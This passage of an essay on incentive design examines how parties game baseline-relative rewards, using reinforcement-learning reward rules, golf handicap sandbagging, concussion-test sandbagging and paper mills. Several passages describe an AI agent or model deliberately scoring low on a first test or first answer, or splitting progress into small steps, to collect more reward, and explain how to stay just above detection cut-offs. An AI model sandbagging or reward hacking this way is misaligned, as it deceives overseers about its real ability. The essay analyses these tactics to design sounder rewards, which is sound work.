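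*Left Behind by Optimal Design* reports a later trial, in Tanzanian primary schools, that was less favourable to the percentile bonus. It compares that bonus with a simpler one, paid for each pupil who reached set levels of proficiency. Both improved learning, and the simpler bonus worked at least as well. A bonus for reaching a fixed level has no baseline for a teacher to lower, but it is harder to earn for teachers whose pupils start far behind.

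## Fixes that make a low baseline costly or detectable

Sometimes only the party being measured can provide the baseline, such as how well a golfer usually plays or how quickly an athlete reacts when healthy. A designer can still penalize a low start by giving the starting score some weight, as with a model's first answer, or make a low start less rewarding, as Macartney's lower target would. Designers can also use the party's best past score as the baseline, look for signs of deliberate failure, or spread the baseline over several tests.

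### Counting only new best scores

Under a best-so-far rule, a score earns nothing unless it beats every earlier one, and then it earns only the difference. Write B_t for the best score up to test t. The rewards over T tests add up to

(B₁ − B₀) + (B₂ − B₁) + … + (B_T − B_{T−1}) = B_T − S₀,

because the best score at the start is simply the first score, S₀. An agent that scores 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0.3 for the second test and 0.1 for the last, so forgetting and relearning gains it nothing. But if it throws the first test and scores 0.2, its total rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

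The sum comes out this way only if each reward equals the gain. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces* (2024) trains agents to search for new theories in particle physics. One of its rewards equals the new best score plus the gain. Going from 0 to 1 in one step then earns 2, while four equal steps earn 3.5. The paper acknowledges that different routes to the same result can earn very different rewards, and also tries fixed rewards for passing certain milestones. In *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic* (2026), every new best earns the same top reward, so ten tiny improvements earn ten times as much as one large one. An agent that could plan around either rule would split its progress into many small steps.

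Luck can also make the reward too low or too high. If an agent with a true ability of 0.5 happens to score 0.8 on its first test, it earns nothing while its ability climbs from 0.5 to nearly 0.8. Lucky scores on later tests can earn a reward without any improvement. If chance moves each score by about 0.1 (one standard deviation), an agent that never improves will earn about 0.15 on average over ten tests, because its best score is likely to be a lucky one. An evaluator can reduce this unearned reward by repeating the test before rewarding a new record.

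Another option is to let old records expire. In *Ranked Reward* (2018), an agent earns +1 if its result beats, say, the 75th percentile of its recent results and −1 if it falls short. A lucky score soon drops out of the comparison, but so does a score that reflects real skill. With a memory of 100 games, an agent could play badly for about 75 games until the threshold fell, then improve slightly each game and collect +1 for hundreds of games in a row. Training is unlikely to teach an agent this strategy, because each game's reward trains only the moves in that game, but a person who planned a season ahead could easily use it.

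### Golf handicaps

Golfers do plan ahead, and golf has a baseline of this kind. A handicap is roughly the number of strokes a player may subtract from her score, so that people of different abilities can compete. Lower scores are better in golf, so a player can improve her chances of winning prizes by inflating her handicap, which golfers call sandbagging.

The R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation* defines a golfer's handicap as the average of her best 8 results from her last 20, each adjusted for course difficulty. A deliberately bad round therefore raises her handicap only if it displaces a good one. Suppose her results average 18 strokes with a standard deviation of 3. If she plays honestly, her handicap is about 15.2. If she deliberately plays badly in 10 of the 20 rounds, her best 8 come from the other 10, and her handicap rises only to about 17.0.

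She can gain more by playing badly in all twenty rounds, but the rules limit how far her handicap can rise. They compare her new handicap with her lowest in the previous 365 days, count only half of any rise beyond the first 3 strokes, and cap the total rise at 5. If she plays every round 10 strokes worse than she could, her handicap stops at 20.2. Once the low figure is more than a year old, her handicap can start rising again.

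The rules also lower her handicap when she finally plays well. According to USGA's *Exceptional Score Reduction*, a result 7.0 to 9.9 strokes better than a player's handicap takes one stroke off each of her last 20 results, and a result at least 10 strokes better takes off two. The reduction fades as she posts new scores. Honest players rarely trigger it. Pope of Slope's *Scotland Course and Slope Ratings* puts the odds of a mid-range player beating her handicap by eight strokes at 1 in 1,138, under older rules.

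Our sandbagger wouldn't trigger it often either. With a handicap of 20.2, she needs a result of 13.2 or better, which she would manage in about one honest round in 18. Her average honest round is 2 strokes better than her handicap, when it should be nearly 3 strokes worse. She can also miss a few putts on purpose if a round is going too well. Golf Digest's *Inside the mind of a sandbagger* mentions players who choose when to play badly and track which scores are about to drop out of the calculation.

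Nobody seems to have measured how much sandbagging remains under the current rules, which date from 2020. In *Sandbagging*, Sachau, Simmering and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 2,400 golfers, and the vast majority said they wouldn't sandbag even if it were common and nobody could catch them. Sachau told Oberle (2014), in *Studying Sand (baggers)*, that 4% were willing to, and that the best predictor was believing that others sandbag. People may understate their own dishonesty in a survey, and even 4% of a field of 150 is six players, enough to take most of the prizes. Pope of Slope (2010) describes one tournament whose organizers disqualified 30 players after checking how likely their scores were.

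Counting only the best rounds also disadvantages honest but weaker players. Scientific American's *Held Back by a Golf Handicap?* reports that Lawrence Kupper and colleagues found better golfers had a 60 to 70% chance of winning under the older system. That may be because weaker golfers are less consistent, so their usual round is further from their best.

### Looking for deliberate failure

Many athletes take a test of memory and reaction time before the season. If they later hit their heads, they retake it, and they can't play if their score has dropped a lot. An athlete who does badly on the first test will show a smaller drop after an injury. She gains from a low baseline for the same reason as the tutor's pupil, although she wants to look unharmed rather than improved.

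The most commonly used baseline test for concussion, ImPACT, takes about 25 minutes on a computer. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* lists its five built-in checks for invalid baselines. One flags anyone who gets less than 69% right when learning a list of words.

In 2012 the psychologist Kristi Erdal asked 75 former college athletes to do badly on purpose. Eight got past the checks by doing only slightly worse than they could, according to her employer, Colorado College (2012). Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection*, coached some participants on how to fail and left others to work it out. In *Computerized neurocognitive assessments and detection of the malingering athlete*, researchers told 20 rugby players to underperform without making it obvious. Of these four studies,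 only Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, randomly assigned people to separate sandbagging and honest groups, with 40 told to fail and 37 to do their best.

| Experiment | Built-in checks missed | Additional checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Erdal | 11% | – |
| Schatz and Glatts, uncoached | 40% | 5% |
| Schatz and Glatts, coached | 25% | 0% |
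| Rugby players | 30% | 0% |
| Raab and colleagues | 50% | 35% |

The additional checks differ between studies. For Raab and colleagues, the last column shows what would happen if testers flagged anyone with a main score in the bottom 1%.

Coaching didn't help the sandbaggers in Schatz and Glatts' experiment, since the checks caught more of the coached group. But their percentages are all multiples of five, so the groups may have been as small as 20, and the difference would then be three people. It's also hard to know how well these results carry over to real athletes, who have more to gain and can prepare for longer. Butler University notes that ImPACT's manual cites a detection rate of 89%, the same as Erdal's and the highest in the table. *An updated review of the prevalence of invalid performance* (2022) puts the overall rate at 60%.

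The checks flagged none of Raab and colleagues' 37 honest participants, although a group that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. Liu, Iverson and colleagues (2024) found in *The prevalence and correlates of scores falling below ImPACT embedded validity indicators* that, in ordinary use, the checks flagged 7.2% of 66,998 adolescents' baselines. The share was 16.4% among those with learning disabilities and 11.1% among those with attention problems. Some of those flagged may have been sandbagging, but many probably just found the test hard.

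Stricter checks catch more sandbaggers but also flag more honest people. In the 2022 review, they caught 73% to 100% of the people told to fail, but flagged 22% to 35% of ordinary baselines, compared with 6% for the built-in checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 athletes deliberately do badly on the baseline test. Checks that catch 60% of those 50 and flag 6% of all athletes will flag 60 people, 30 of them honest. Checks that catch 95% and flag 28% of all athletes will flag 280, about 232 of them honest.

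With so many false alarms, retesting people makes more sense than accusing them. In *Valid but invalid*, Walton, Broshek and colleagues retested 112 university athletes who had passed the checks but scored below the 16th percentile on at least one measure. After one or two more attempts, 98 no longer had any score that low. Practice and regression to the mean would account for some of that improvement. If testers keep the best attempt, the result is a best-so-far baseline, which an athlete can still game by deliberately scoring low every time.

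The same two explanations could explain a result in *The impact of motivation on neuropsychological performance* (Bailey, Echemendia and Arnett, 2006). On several tests, athletes with low baselines improved more after a brain injury than athletes with high ones. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to poor motivation at the first test, but they grouped the athletes by their first scores, so regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

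An athlete who knows the cut-offs can aim just above them, so the checks limit how far she lowers her score but don't stop her from lowering it. Similarly, a model that lost reward only for obviously bad first answers could still gain by giving slightly bad ones.

Some checks for deliberate failure work only if the people being tested don't know about them. *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* describes a task in which people adjust two circles until they look the same size. Concussed and healthy people do about equally well, so a very bad result suggests that someone is failing on purpose. But someone who knows what the task is for can do it properly and fail the other tasks.

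Doctors can also do without the baseline. *The utility of post concussion neuropsychological data* (2012) found that post-injury scores alone identified most of the college athletes whose performance had clearly declined. Athletes then have no baseline test to sandbag, but doctors could miss an unusually able athlete who has declined a lot and still scores as well as most people.

### Several baselines, or one at an unknown time

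Suppose a pupil's baseline is the average of four tests she takes in September. If she deliberately scores 20 points low on one test, her baseline falls by only 5. To lower it by 20, she has to do the same on all four, which takes four times the effort and gives someone four chances to notice. If each low score had an independent 50% chance of being detected, she would get away with all four only once in 16 tries. In practice the chances aren't independent, because someone who knows how to avoid detection once can usually do it again.

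Averaging also reduces the effect of luck on the baseline. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, pupils who scored 0.3 on one test showed a false gain of 0.10 on the next. If 0.3 is instead their average over four such tests, the false gain shrinks to 0.04.

With less noise, one thrown test is also easier to spot. A 50 alongside three 70s looks suspicious, but four 50s look like the work of a weaker pupil. A pupil who knows the rule will therefore lower all four scores by the same amount. Using the highest of the four as the baseline would make it useless to throw one, two or three tests, but not all four. It would also set honest pupils' baselines too high. If chance moves each score by about 5 points, the highest of four is on average about 5 points above a pupil's true level, so a pupil who hadn't changed would appear to have got worse.

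If a school picks the baseline tests at random afterwards, a student has to throw more tests to lower her baseline by the same amount. Suppose she takes 20 weekly quizzes, and the school then averages four of them, picked at random, to set the baseline. Throwing one quiz by 20 points lowers the baseline by 1 point on average, compared with 5 if she had known which four would count. If a bad quiz hurts her as much as 2 points of measured improvement help her, she will throw the four quizzes if she knows which they are, but none if she doesn't. If the quizzes count for nothing else, she will throw all 20. The later quizzes also overstate where she began, because she learns during those weeks.

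The paper mills in Maine show how large the cost may have to be. Rumford spent about $24,000 a day to inflate its baseline, and Lincoln about $2,000. Suppose the grid operator had drawn its five baseline days at random from the first 100 working days, and the mills had turned down their generators on all 100. Rumford would have spent $2.4 million to receive $2.84 million, and Lincoln $200,000 to receive $379,000. Both would still have made money, though someone might have noticed their generators running low for five months. The operator would have had to draw from about 120 days to make Rumford lose money, and about 190 to make Lincoln lose money.
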